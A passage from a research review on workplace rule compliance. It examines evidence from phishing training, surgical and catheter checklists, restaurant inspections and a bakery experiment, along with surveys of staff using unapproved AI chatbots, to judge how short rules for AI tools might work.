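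The study tested a specific email sent soon after a breach, which is very different from a slogan staff learn in advance. Staff already had a rule, and it hadn't stopped these 444 people. The email was short, but nobody compared it with a longer one, so its brevity may have had nothing to do with the result. It also didn't reduce the number of decisions staff had to make. It was most like help at the moment of action, though it arrived a few hours after one action and before the next.

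The most important information in the email may have been that the hospital was monitoring staff. A survey at a medical centre in Taiwan, *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, partly fits this explanation. The more computer monitoring staff perceived, the less their intention to comply depended on how certain they thought punishment was. However, the survey asked a convenience sample about their intentions and didn't observe their behaviour. As with the Swiss phishing warning sent to the employee's manager, it is hard to separate the effect of the reminder from the effect of the threat.

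To send staff similar messages about chatbots, an employer would need logs of their prompts, and privacy law limits how it can use those logs. Breaches would also be harder to detect than improper access to patient records, which a hospital can check by comparing who opened a record with who is treating the patient. Software can find a name in a prompt fairly easily, but it may miss a paragraph that identifies a patient by an unusual illness and a small village.

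### Catching an email before it goes

A message the same evening is too late when an email has gone to the wrong person, because the recipient already has the information. Tuttle (2026) reports in *Misdirected Email* that 98% of 300 security and IT professionals surveyed by the security company Abnormal AI considered this mistake a significant risk. The survey measured opinions, so it can't show which precautions work.

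Software can try to catch a misaddressed email just before it is sent. *Preventing Information Leaks in Email* (Carvalho and Cohen, 2007) treats a wrong recipient as an outlier, an address that doesn't fit with the rest of the message and its recipients. Two years later, Google added a similar feature to Gmail, which displayed "Got the wrong Bob?" when a user seemed about to write to someone by mistake (*Gmail tool catches misdirected messages*, 2009).

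*Analyzing group E-mail exchange to detect data leakage* describes a later method, which identifies groups of people in an organisation who write to each other about the same topics. It approves a recipient if the new message fits a topic that the sender and recipient share, even if they have never written to each other. In a test on the email archive of the energy company Enron, the method detected 87% of the wrong recipients.

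That test measured only the software. No one saw a warning while writing an email, so we can't tell from it how many people would have stopped to check the address. Carvalho (2011), in *User Study*, noted that tests on stored email had left questions unanswered, including whether such methods really catch leaks and how often leaks happen. This evidence is much more limited than the evidence on phishing.

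False alarms could be a serious problem even if the software is good. Suppose staff send 10,000 emails, ten of them to the wrong person, and the software catches 87% of the mistakes but also flags 1% of the correct addresses. Staff would get about nine useful warnings and 100 false ones. If they found that eleven out of twelve warnings were wrong, they would probably start dismissing them without looking. The same would probably happen with a chatbot that displayed "Does this contain patient data?" every time someone pasted in some text.

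Safeguards can help staff at the moment of action without interrupting them. Doctors sometimes order a drug or test for the wrong patient because they have the wrong record open. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* includes compromised confidentiality among the harms that such mix-ups can cause. One remedy is to show the patient's photograph at the top of the record, which gives the doctor nothing extra to read or click. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* examined about 2.6 million orders for 71,851 patients and found that orders for the wrong patient were significantly less common when the record displayed a photograph.

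Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found something similar at a children's hospital system. They counted how often a clinician cancelled an order and then placed it for another patient, a sign that the first order was a mistake. The odds of this were 40% lower when the patient's record had a photograph. Neither study assigned photographs at random, and patients without one may have been harder to identify for other reasons, such as arriving in an emergency. The second study adjusted for differences between patients, clinicians and circumstances, but such adjustments are rarely complete. Both studies also counted medical orders, not disclosures of information. The equivalent for email might be to show the recipient's photograph and department beside the address.

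The best moment for help isn't always just before a decision. The FTC's workshop summary, *Putting Disclosures to the Test* (2016), describes two experiments in which the researcher Rebecca Balebako randomly varied whether people saw a quiz app's privacy notice before downloading the app or at some point afterwards. In both experiments, people who saw the notice before downloading were significantly less likely to answer questions about it correctly than people who saw it once the app was installed. Perhaps the people who saw it before downloading were thinking about getting the app and treated the notice as an obstacle.

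These experiments tested timing and measured what people remembered, not whether they protected their information. Still, they raise doubts about the approach of the software companies that made developers read the policy before using a chatbot. Someone who has just opened a chatbot wants to get on with the task, so a line of text beside the box where they paste a letter might work better than a page they have to click past first.

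## Before-and-after studies and workplace records

Most employers will judge their AI rules without a randomised trial, either by introducing a rule and seeing whether incidents fall or by looking through records they already have. Researchers have used both methods on a large scale in hospitals and other workplaces. They have followed ordinary staff, often for years, and in some studies have counted infections and deaths, which few of the trials above could do.

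The weakness of these studies is that nobody decided at random who got the rule or when. Suppose a hospital has three chatbot leaks in February, bans staff from entering patient data into chatbots in March, and records one leak in April. The ban may have worked, but a better month tends to follow an unusually bad one anyway. Leaks might also have been falling since the autumn, or staff who fear punishment may have stopped reporting them.

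### Five practices in Michigan

Doctors in intensive care often put a tube called a central venous catheter into one of a patient's large veins, and bacteria can enter the blood along it. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) describes a programme, run mostly in Michigan, to prevent these infections. It asked clinicians to do five things: wash their hands, use full sterile barriers when inserting the catheter, clean the skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, avoid the vein in the groin if possible, and remove catheters that patients no longer needed.

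The analysis covers 103 intensive care units. Before the programme, they averaged 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days (one catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day). After 16 to 18 months, the average was 1.4. The estimated fall was 66% in a statistical model that accounted for hospital size and teaching status.

The median unit went from 2.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days to none, but a two-thirds reduction in the infection rate would be enough to produce that result. A typical unit had only about 500 catheter-days in three months, so at the old rate it would expect one or two infections in that time. If the rate fell by two-thirds, it would expect about one every six months. By chance, it would then have no infections in roughly 60% of quarters, which is enough to make the median zero.

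The fall is large, but the five-item list was only part of the programme. Staff received training and had a cart with all the supplies they needed. Someone used a checklist during the procedure and, except in an emergency, staff could stop a doctor who skipped a step. Teams discussed removing catheters on daily rounds and regularly received their own infection figures. The units also introduced a broader safety programme, a daily goals sheet and measures against pneumonia. Pronovost and colleagues did not measure the effect of each part.

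Some of the improvement may not have depended on staff remembering what to do. When the project began, 13 of the 67 hospitals included chlorhexidine in their catheter kits. The researchers wrote to the chief executives asking them to stock it, and six weeks later 43 hospitals had it on the catheter carts.

The researchers could not afford to observe catheter insertions, so they don't know how often doctors followed the five practices. They also had no baseline figures for 48 units, mostly because those units started the programme immediately. The missing figures probably don't explain the result, because the fall was even larger in the 53 units with complete data. A general downward trend is harder to rule out, because the study had no comparison group of units that stayed out of the programme, although the researchers argue that similar falls did not occur outside Michigan.

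### The same list in England

Matching Michigan, an English programme that ran from April 2009 to March 2011, tested the trend explanation, partly by design. More than 200 intensive care units joined in four successive groups, so units still waiting could serve as a comparison for those that had started.

*Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* reports that infections in adult units fell by 60%, but that units varied substantially in how they detected and reported infections. The final rate was 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days, almost the same as Michigan's. By the usual standard of a before-and-after study, the programme succeeded.

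But *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) reports that infections were falling just as fast in units that had not yet joined. Infections that patients had acquired outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, were falling at the same rate. The programme had no clear effect beyond this wider decline across English hospitals. Comparing only the first and last months would have made the programme appear responsible for the whole 60% fall.

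The waiting units were an imperfect comparison because their staff could read about the five practices and start early. But starting early can't easily explain the fall in infections acquired outside intensive care.

Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 units, 17 of them in the programme, and interviewed 98 staff. One of the 17 transformed its practices in response to the programme, five stepped up existing efforts, and 11 changed little.

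Weak adoption was therefore part of the explanation, but many units had also already adopted most of the practices, which had been national policy since 2007 and which the health department had promoted heavily. In Michigan, by contrast, the checklist was new. English staff had also been through years of infection-control campaigns, which many considered harsh. Some saw this one as another order from above, and a consultant complained that it "was dumped on top of us".

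English units also received less support. Michigan's teams began with weekly conference calls for six weeks and met every six months at workshops lasting up to two days. English units attended two training events of a day or less, and the organisers dropped the conference calls because so few people joined.

The English result therefore suggests that relaunching rules staff already know, with modest support, adds little. It doesn't show that the five practices are useless. A hospital could see similarly little effect from a slogan that repeats its existing ban on entering patient data into AI tools.

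Later research gives some evidence that part of Michigan's improvement was real. Dixon-Woods and colleagues cite a cluster-randomised trial in another setting, in which infections in hospitals using the programme fell faster than the general trend. They also cite a comparison of 95 Michigan hospitals with 364 others nearby, in which deaths in hospital fell more in Michigan but the fall in deaths within 30 days was not significantly different. It is unclear how much of the 66% improvement came from the programme, and how much of the programme's effect came from the list.

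### The surgical checklist

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes and colleagues, 2009) tested the best-known workplace checklist, a 19-item WHO list, at eight hospitals in eight countries. The surgical team goes through it aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges.

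Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared the three months before each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with the three months after.

| | Eight hospitals, before | Eight hospitals, after | Ontario, before | Ontario, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 3,733 | 3,955 | 109,341 | 106,370 |
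| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Both declines in the eight hospitals were statistically significant, but neither decline in Ontario was. The Ontario figures are adjusted for differences between patients, and the two studies defined complications differently, so the changes within each study are more comparable than the levels.

The checklist may still have had some effect in Ontario. A fall in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65% would mean about 60 fewer deaths in three months, which matters if it is real. The margin of error runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. That range allows for a modest benefit but rules out anything like the first study's result, where the odds fell by nearly half.

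Weak adoption could plausibly explain the difference. Ontario hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly all operations, but staff can tick a box without stopping to talk. In an editorial published with the study, the surgeon Lucian Leape argued that actual use was probably much lower. Even in the eight original hospitals, where researchers were involved, the share of patients who received all six tracked safety measures rose only from about a third to just over half.

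Other changes could have contributed to the first result. The eight hospitals introduced the checklist with local teams and training, and staff knew that researchers were collecting data on them. A long-term decline in deaths is a less convincing explanation, because deaths would have had to halve within months. Such a decline also can't explain Ontario's result, since it would have made the checklist look more effective than it was.

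Ontario's hospitals also started with lower death rates, and many may already have been doing much of what the checklist required. This would have left less to gain, as in the English catheter programme. Leape's argument applies to AI rules too. If staff must tick "output checked" to send a letter, the employer will soon record almost full compliance, even if few staff read the letter.

### Which restaurant rules get broken

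Records can also show which of an organisation's rules people break most often. Vanderbilt University's *Why some rules are meant to be broken* describes a study of restaurant hygiene by David Lehman, Bruce Cooil and Rangaraj Ramanujam. They used records of 1,011 inspections at 289 restaurants in Santa Monica, California, over three years. Inspectors check many rules on each visit, so the records contained more than 80,000 observations of a restaurant following or breaking a rule.

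The researchers measured a rule's complexity in two ways. One was its number of components, the separate parts a restaurant has to get right. The other was its number of connections to other rules. "Keep cooked food hot, check it with a thermometer and write down the temperature" has several components but can stand alone. "Store this food as the rule on raw meat requires" has a single component, but the cook also needs to know the other rule. (Both examples are invented.)

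The study found that restaurants broke complex rules more often. They broke rules with both many components and many connections more often than the two separate effects would predict if added together. Suppose, using invented figures, that restaurants break a simple rule 5% of the time, one with many components 8% and one with many connections 7%. Adding the two increases predicts 10% for a rule with both, and the study's finding implies a rate above that.

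The pattern was different for fixing violations, which restaurants were more likely to do if the rule had many components but less likely to do if it had many connections to other rules. This may be because an inspector can point to the component that failed, whereas a manager who changes something connected to other rules has to check those too. Violations of rules with both kinds of complexity were harder to fix than average, but not by as much as the researchers expected.

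This is the most direct evidence so far that the form of a rule affects compliance, but nobody assigned complexity at random. Authorities may write long rules for tasks that are difficult anyway, such as cooling a large pot of soup safely. A rule with more parts, like the six-step hand rub, also gives staff more chances to miss one.

Counting connections is still useful for AI rules, because even a short rule can have many. "Use Copilot in line with local policy" is only seven words, but the receptionist has to find and understand another document to follow it. The national NHS policy is complex in both ways, because it sets several conditions of its own and local rules take precedence over it.

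### Seventeen phishing campaigns

Phishing records let researchers follow the same people for years. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* analyses 17 simulated phishing campaigns at a large American research university between June 2016 and February 2020, covering 19,341 employees and 192,840 emails. Anyone who clicked saw a training page, whose design varied between campaigns.

Employees who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who had not clicked. Clicking might make people more likely to click again, for example because nothing bad happened. Or some people's jobs or habits might make them more likely to click on any email.

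The researchers used statistical models to separate these explanations. They estimate that a click raised the chance of clicking on the next email by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Lasting differences between people probably explain much of the original gap of nearly 11 points.

The analysis then compares the training pages. After a page with none of the studied features, a click raised the chance of another by about 6.2 percentage points. The increase was 1.3 points after pages with "emotion or heuristic framing" and 0.1 points after pages that also had a prompt to report suspicious emails. Pages that showed the original email with notes on its suspicious details did slightly worse than pages without such notes.

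This result is weaker support for short rules over detailed explanation than it first appears, because the study's codebook says a page has emotion or heuristic framing if it uses either emotional cues, such as warning language, or simple rules of thumb. The improvement could therefore come entirely from the warnings. One early page, a bulleted list of quick tips, is listed among the pages without this framing, although the researchers describe its content as "concise rules of thumb".

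The comparison has other problems, because the university did not assign the features at random:

- Only the first two campaigns, in summer 2016, had pages with none of the features. Pages with emotion or heuristic framing first appeared in November 2018, when many employees had already been through several campaigns.
- Every page with this framing also had notes on the email. The figures of 1.3 and 0.1 points are therefore the model's estimates for pages that no employee saw.
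- Every email that led to such a page tried to arouse curiosity, and people who fell for curiosity emails were less likely to click again in general. The type of email could explain some of what looks like an effect of the page.

All three figures also come from the model that gives the upper estimate of 7.1 points. If the true effect of a click is closer to 1.4 points, even a perfect page could not reduce it by much. The evidence that the notes cause harm is weaker still, because the apparent harm disappears in a comparison model that doesn't adjust for lasting differences between employees.

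Everyone who clicked saw a page, so the study can't show whether a page is better than none. The UC San Diego Health trial could test that because its control group saw only an error message.

Clicking on one phishing email raised the chance of clicking on the next by about 4 percentage points when the two emails used none of the same persuasion tactics, such as urgency or authority, and by about 11 points when they used exactly the same ones. People seem to be vulnerable to particular tactics, and one training page often doesn't change that. Similarly, a receptionist who has pasted a patient's letter into the wrong chatbot may be most likely to make the same mistake with another letter, so follow-up training should probably have them practise that task before it covers AI safety in general.

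### A bakery that removed two checklists

The studies so far test whether rules and checklists prevent harm, but paperwork also has downsides. *Is This Really Kneaded?* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2026) measured them in a randomised experiment at a German bakery chain with 145 stores. The hospital programmes, restaurant records and phishing campaigns in this section were not randomised experiments.

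The chain's stores had 22 checklists. In interviews, workers estimated that they spent more than five hours a week on them, and store managers more than eight. The researchers looked for time-consuming checklists that seemed of little use, and the company removed two of them from a randomly chosen half of the stores.

Employees signed the operational checklist every day to confirm that they had done things such as making eye contact and smiling. Many found it insulting. They used the daily protocol to record the cash in each register, sold-out products, computer problems and messages for the next shift. Workers spent about half an hour a week on each form.

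Over the next ten months, sales were 2.7% higher in the stores without the two checklists, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Four managers left those stores, compared with ten in the other stores. The researchers found no increase in wasted food and theft combined, and no drop in undercover shoppers' scores.

Departures fell among workers who had completed an apprenticeship but rose among untrained workers, and the difference between the two groups is statistically significant. Friebel and colleagues suggest that untrained workers may benefit from the structure a checklist provides.

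Before the experiment, the chain's 15 regional managers predicted which stores would do better without the checklists. Sales rose by 5.2% in those stores and did not change in the others. The managers often mentioned that a team communicated well or would be glad to have less bureaucracy. They seem to have known things about their stores that the company's data did not capture, since staff experience and store size did not reliably predict where sales would rise.

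The improvement doesn't seem to come from the time saved, because sales did not rise more in stores that had spent longer on the daily protocol. Employees in the stores without the checklists reported more trust between themselves and headquarters, and more commitment to their store. This fits the idea of a compliance budget, although the study did not test whether staff became more willing to follow other rules. The company had also announced the change with a message saying that it trusted staff, which may have had its own effect.

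The experiment removed paperwork but left the rules in force. Staff still had to arrange the doughnuts correctly, they still got instructions for doing so in a weekly newsletter, and undercover shoppers still visited. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether a short rule works better than a detailed one, but it does show that an employer can sometimes stop asking for signatures without a measurable loss of quality. Afterwards, the company dropped the operational checklist everywhere but brought back the daily protocol, which some workers had found useful for coordinating their work.

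Friebel and colleagues set out the trade-off in a simple model:

**Gain from removing a checklist = time cost + cost in morale − (chance of a problem × chance the checklist catches it × cost of the problem)**

Suppose a clinic asks staff to fill in a form each time they use AI to draft a letter, and the form costs £1 per letter in time and goodwill. If one letter in 200 contains a serious error and the form leads staff to catch half of those errors, it prevents one error for every 400 letters, at a cost of £400. That is probably too much to pay to prevent an error in a letter about parking, but worth paying for one about a drug dose, so the clinic could keep the form for clinical letters and drop it for the rest.

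## Surveys and interviews with staff who use AI

The studies of hand-rubbing, phishing and paperwork did not involve AI tools. Evidence on AI rules comes largely from surveys and interviews, in which staff describe their own behaviour or managers describe what they think their staff do. People can explain why they broke a rule, which a log of clicks doesn't record, but the log is a more reliable measure of how often they broke it.

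### How common unapproved use is

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) reports on a 2025 global study of about 48,000 people, in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policy and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it. The study found that 58% of employees regularly used AI at work. Free public tools (70%) were more common than tools from the employer (42%), and some people used both.

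The 44% can include staff who broke a policy with an approved tool, as well as those who used shadow AI. A Liverpool receptionist who pasted a patient's letter into Copilot Chat would count. The 61% covers employees who hid their use of AI, whether or not they broke a rule. If both figures refer to the same group, at least 17% of employees hid their use without admitting that they had broken any policy.

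The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security, published a post on shadow AI on 7 September 2026. The post cited another organisation's survey, which found that 71% of UK employees had used AI tools their employer had not approved. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* attributes the figure to Microsoft, which had published it in *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations*.

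Microsoft commissioned the research company Censuswide to survey 2,003 UK employees in October 2025. Microsoft sells workplace AI, so it had a commercial interest in a large figure, though that doesn't make the figure wrong. The head of its UK business used the results to argue that employers need "enterprise-grade" tools.

The 71% covers anyone who had used an unapproved consumer AI tool at work, even once. Microsoft also reports that 51% still did so every week. Its announcement doesn't include the wording of the question. That could matter a lot, because an employee whose company has never mentioned AI might reasonably call ChatGPT "unapproved", although using it breaks no rule.

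Other surveys produced lower figures. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* describes a Cybernews survey of more than 1,000 US employees. Butler's *Shadow AI in government* (2026) gives a figure for government professionals. SC UK's *Research* covers a survey of 500 cybersecurity professionals by Mindgard, an AI security company.

| Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
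| UK employees | Having used unapproved consumer AI tools at work | 71% |
| US employees | Using AI tools their company had not formally approved | 59% |
| Employees worldwide | Using AI in ways that broke their employer's policy | 44% |
| Government professionals | Using AI tools their organisation had not sanctioned | 27% |
| Cybersecurity professionals | Using AI through personal accounts or unapproved browser extensions | 24% |

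The surveys asked different people about slightly different things, so the differences in their results don't show that British staff are less obedient than American ones. Together, the surveys suggest that unapproved use is common, but they don't establish whether a quarter of staff do it or most of them.

Some staff who use unapproved AI tools probably know the rules and break them anyway. Cybersecurity professionals presumably know the risks better than most, yet about a quarter of them used personal accounts or unapproved extensions. In the Cybernews survey, 93% of executives and senior managers, who often have some say in the rules, used unapproved tools.

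### A survey of 224 ChatGPT users

*Chat First, Worry Later* (Nirschl, Glas and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people whose employer has an AI policy know more about what happens to their data. The researchers surveyed 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT at work, recruiting them by email and through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Of these, 103 said their employer had some policy on using ChatGPT. The other 121 said there was none or did not know of one.

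Participants judged eleven statements about how ChatGPT handles data, including one about whether its privacy policy guarantees to remove identifying details from personal information. They could answer true, false or unsure, and "unsure" counted as wrong. Those with a policy got 39% right on average, compared with 34% for those without. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to only about half a statement. Both groups scored below the roughly 50% expected from guessing true or false every time.

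Nirschl and colleagues report that 90% of participants wrongly believed their personal information would be anonymised, although some of them may only have been unsure. This mistake could be dangerous at work, because an employee who believes it might see no harm in pasting a patient's letter into an AI tool.

The survey can't show that policies improve knowledge. Nirschl and colleagues acknowledge that organisations that already take privacy seriously may be more likely both to write a policy and to employ people who know about data. Knowledge could also affect the answers about policies, because someone interested in data protection is more likely to have noticed their employer's policy. Colleagues who missed it would end up in the "no policy" group.

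The data are also old. Nirschl and colleagues don't give the survey dates, but they mention that ChatGPT's Team plan had launched less than a month before, which puts the survey in early 2024. Few workplaces had bought a business version by then, and the survey didn't record which version people used. Which version they used also affects the marking, because the business versions don't use customers' data for training by default.

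Participants with a policy used ChatGPT for more kinds of task (3.3 on average, compared with 2.7), but no more often. Nirschl and colleagues conclude that policies encourage wider use. However, the sample included only people who used ChatGPT, so the survey would miss the most restrictive policies, which are bans that all staff obeyed.

The researchers also compared policies that limit who may use ChatGPT, for example only certain departments or trained staff, with policies that limit how they may use it, for example by requiring them to anonymise data or by forbidding personal information. Neither type had a clear effect on how often people used ChatGPT or on how many kinds of task they used it for. Nirschl and colleagues suggest that having a policy matters more than what it contains.

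The sample is too small to support that conclusion. The comparison could include only the 103 people with a policy. With that many people, a link as weak as the one between having a policy and knowing about data would reach statistical significance only about a third of the time. Many participants also had several kinds of restriction at once (the 103 ticked 225 boxes in total), which makes the effects harder to separate.

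More importantly, the comparison doesn't separate short rules from detailed policies. A ban on entering personal information would count as the same type whether it was one line in an email or a chapter in a handbook. The survey also had no question about whether people had entered confidential data, so it can't show which type of policy protects such data better.

### Why staff go round the rules

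For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 leaders at 27 Australian organisations that provide communications, energy or water, between December 2025 and April 2026. Only one organisation had seen no shadow AI, which it put down to blocking unapproved tools early. A leader at another organisation estimated that 80% or 90% of people were using unapproved tools.

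For *Between Policy and Practice* (2026), Neumann, Bischof and colleagues interviewed 17 software developers, product owners and coaches at three German companies between March and May 2025. The paper uses invented names for the companies: Dinoco (a huge car maker), GMT (a software company with about 150 employees) and Insight Inc. (a consultancy of eight).

Slow approval is a common complaint. Some of the Australian organisations plan their spending four or five years ahead, while staff can open a free chatbot in a minute. By the time one of these organisations had written its policy, people were already using ChatGPT, and they carried on. At Dinoco, the compliance department had not approved ChatGPT, so developers had an informal understanding that they used it in their "private time", though several said they used it for work.

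Approved tools can also be worse or less convenient than the alternatives. Australian leaders said staff kept using public chatbots after their organisations introduced approved ones, particularly where staff found the approved tool lacking. In Germany, some licensed tools were of little use because data-protection rules barred staff from entering the material they worked on. The Liverpool ban could have the same effect, since most letters a receptionist might want to shorten contain patient information.

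Some organisations have unclear guidance or none. Insight Inc. had no formal rules, and one of its coaches said people often relied on personal judgement and experience. One Australian leader described staff using an approved tool on data they were allowed to see, but for a purpose nobody had assessed. At another organisation, an analysis of this kind revealed a colleague's pay. A rule that names the permitted tool and data would not have prevented this.

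Staff may not get the training a policy requires. GMT's policy requires at least two training sessions a year on AI and the law. Some of the staff interviewed had never heard of these sessions, while others said the sessions only explained the company's guideline and didn't teach them to use the tools.

GMT also requires two independent, authorised people to review any AI-generated content and approve it by email before anyone uses it. A developer who accepts dozens of short suggestions a day would need dozens of pairs of approvals. Neumann and colleagues call the rule unworkable, and it would quickly use up a compliance budget.

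Employees may also keep quiet about using AI for reasons other than breaking rules. Some of the German interviewees worried that their supervisors would ask awkward questions if they used it, especially if it produced nothing useful. This could help explain why more people in the global study concealed their use than admitted breaking a policy.

Surveys point to similar reasons, though in less detail. In Microsoft's survey, 41% said they used consumer tools because they were used to them at home, and 28% said their company provided no approved option. The security company BlackFog surveyed 2,000 British and American employees, and SecurityBrief UK covered the results in *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026). Digiworld's *The rising risks of shadow AI in the workplace* reports that 63% of them thought it acceptable to use AI tools without IT oversight if their company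 had approved none. About a fifth (21%) believed their employer would overlook unapproved tools as long as the work was done on time.

### How employers communicate and enforce the rules

Most of the software companies studied by Khojah and colleagues passed on their rules informally, but training was the most common way of getting people to follow them. Managers generally thought training worked better than referring staff to the policy, though no company compared trained staff with untrained ones. One large IT company repeated its training every six months and adapted it to each role, so software testers practised on the kinds of documents they handled at work.

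None of the 11 companies' policies covered what would happen to someone who broke the rules. The managers explained that this had not come up yet. Even when a rule is clear, then, staff have to guess what will happen if they admit a mistake. In a survey of 204 software practitioners in 38 countries, Giray, Demirörs and colleagues (*An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering*, 2025) found that many employers gave staff access to AI tools, but fewer invested in training or clear policies.

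GMT has the most formal system of the German companies. It keeps a list of approved tools, and an internal group of experts examines requests for new ones. Employees have to check for themselves whether an AI model is on the list and, if it isn't, ask for an assessment or find another. ChatGPT was not approved there, but people still used it more than any other tool.

The Australian organisations combined several methods. Some blocked public chatbots, often only after providing an approved one. More of them monitored use instead. Software at one organisation raised over 1,300 alerts in a month about data that might be leaving the organisation, though an alert isn't necessarily a breach. Managers elsewhere used what they saw to start conversations, for example by telling someone who preferred a public chatbot that Copilot could run some of the same models. One organisation showed staff a warning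 each time they opened a tool, telling them not to share sensitive data, similar to the email banners in the Swiss phishing study.

Many of the leaders doubted that blocking could work by itself. Staff can photograph a screen and use a chatbot on their own phone. David Chismon, a technical director at the NCSC, similarly told organisations that they can't hope to block every AI tool, and the agency recommends reducing shadow AI instead of trying to eliminate it.

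### What better wording could fix

Some of the breaches in these studies happened because staff didn't know which tools their employer had approved or which data counted as sensitive. Several Australian leaders blamed most of their incidents on this kind of misunderstanding. A short, precise rule that names the tool and the data could help prevent these breaches, and so could telling GMT's staff that their training exists.

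The developers at Dinoco called their use of ChatGPT "private" because they knew the company had not approved it, so understanding the rules better would not help them. GMT's rule about two reviewers is also clear enough already. A shorter version would still require two reviewers, so the company would have to change the requirement itself, perhaps by limiting it to the outputs that could do the most damage.

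Clear wording helps staff even less when their employer offers no approved tool for the job. The NCSC expects staff to keep adopting new services wherever security policies "cannot meet business needs", according to ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'*. CIR Magazine's *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from ‘shadow AI’* lists as causes both approved tools that don't meet people's needs and policies that are unclear or too restrictive. An employer can rewrite an unclear policy quickly, but providing a suitable tool takes money and a security review.

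If staff open ChatGPT at work out of habit because they use it at home, a reminder might redirect them to the approved chatbot, provided there is one and it is nearly as good. Without one, a clearer ban could just make staff hide their use more carefully. None of these studies tested whether that happens, although several Australian leaders feared it.

The Microsoft figures don't show that 28% of people need a tool and 41% need a reminder, so they can't be used to estimate how much each remedy would achieve. People may have more than one reason, and "it's what I'm used to" is easier to say than "the approved tool is poor" or "I thought nobody would notice".

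### What staff can't or won't report

Surveys may underestimate how many staff use AI, because those who conceal it from their employer may also conceal it from a researcher, even if the survey is anonymous. Some surveys could also overestimate it, because people who take paid surveys online probably use AI more than colleagues who rarely use a computer.

People can't report breaches they didn't notice. Australian leaders complained that suppliers switched on AI features in software their organisations had already approved, sometimes mentioning it only in the small print. An employee who clicks on a new "summarise" button may not know that it is an AI tool, or that nobody has checked where the text goes.

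Even when staff answer honestly, a survey that asks whether they have used unapproved AI may be a poor measure of compliance. In a hypothetical office of 100 people, each person chooses between an approved chatbot and an unapproved one 200 times a year. If 71 of them choose the unapproved one once each, a survey would find that 71% had used unapproved AI, but compliance would be 99.6%. If the same 71 choose it half the time, the survey result would be identical, but compliance would be 64.5%. The survey also wouldn't distinguish asking for lunch ideas from pasting in a medical record.

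In the Australian interviews, the leaders were mostly describing other people's behaviour, so their accounts of staff motives are partly guesswork. They also had some reason to present incidents as minor. Some considered the risk low because no customer data had leaked.

### How far this applies to frontline staff

A clinic receptionist would rarely have that reassurance, because most of what they handle is about patients. The people in these studies mostly do other work. In the survey by Nirschl and colleagues, 75 of the 224 participants worked in IT and technology, 25 in education and research, and only 14 in healthcare and pharmaceuticals. More than three-quarters were under 35. The German interviewees all worked in software teams, and Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues acknowledge that their focus on leaders may under-represent what happens at the front line.

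Microsoft's survey included at least 100 people each from health and social care, education, retail and financial services, but its announcement doesn't give separate figures on unapproved use for these sectors. With a sample of 100, such figures would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points in either direction, and those for health and social care would combine nurses with hospital accountants.

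Some frontline staff have put confidential data into chatbots. Nirschl and colleagues cite a case reported in 2023, in which medical staff at several Australian hospitals used ChatGPT to write clinical reports, entering patient data without the patients' consent. The incident led to a ban. This case doesn't show how common the problem is.

Some of the reasons office staff give probably apply to frontline staff too. A receptionist can be short of time, know a chatbot from home and find that the approved one is not allowed for the task. Other evidence may not apply to them. Software developers tend to know more about where data go and can try out a new tool between meetings. A receptionist on a shared computer, with a patient watching, may have less chance to experiment and less time to ask whether a tool is allowed.

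## Writing short rules for AI tools

Most short rules for AI tools are versions of these five: use only the approved tool, take out names, check the output before you use it, say when AI was used, and if unsure, ask. All five are easy to remember, but they differ in how much harm they address, how easily a busy person can follow them, and how well they work when followed. Recent experiments give some idea of how well removing names and checking output work, but there is much less evidence on the other three.

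### "Use only the approved tool"

This rule addresses confidential data going into the wrong tool. It does nothing about false output.

Staff need to know which tool their employer has approved, and a product name may not be enough to identify it. The Australian Government's *Using public generative AI tools safely and responsibly* warns staff that public and enterprise tools can look alike. Its example is Microsoft 365 Copilot, which some agencies use as an enterprise tool, and Microsoft Copilot, a public website for individuals. A receptionist told to "use Copilot" could open either. "For work, use only Copilot, signed in to your clinic account" is a little longer but makes mistakes less likely.

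No trial has compared staff who had this rule with staff who did not, but a case from the Australian state of Victoria shows what can happen without it. *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by the state's privacy regulator, OVIC, describes how a worker entered a family's names and details of the risks to a child into ChatGPT while drafting a court report. The department had online privacy courses and a general acceptable-use policy for technology, but it had no rule about AI tools and did not block them. In the second half of 2023, nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of the workforce, opened the ChatGPT website. OVIC concluded that nobody could expect staff to learn to use such a new tool from general guidance.

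The case doesn't prove that a specific rule would have stopped the worker. The department later issued AI guidance, whose content OVIC considered broadly suitable. But OVIC still ordered the department to block ChatGPT and similar tools for child protection staff. Staff also need an approved tool that can do the job, since they often bypass the rules without one.

### "Take out names"

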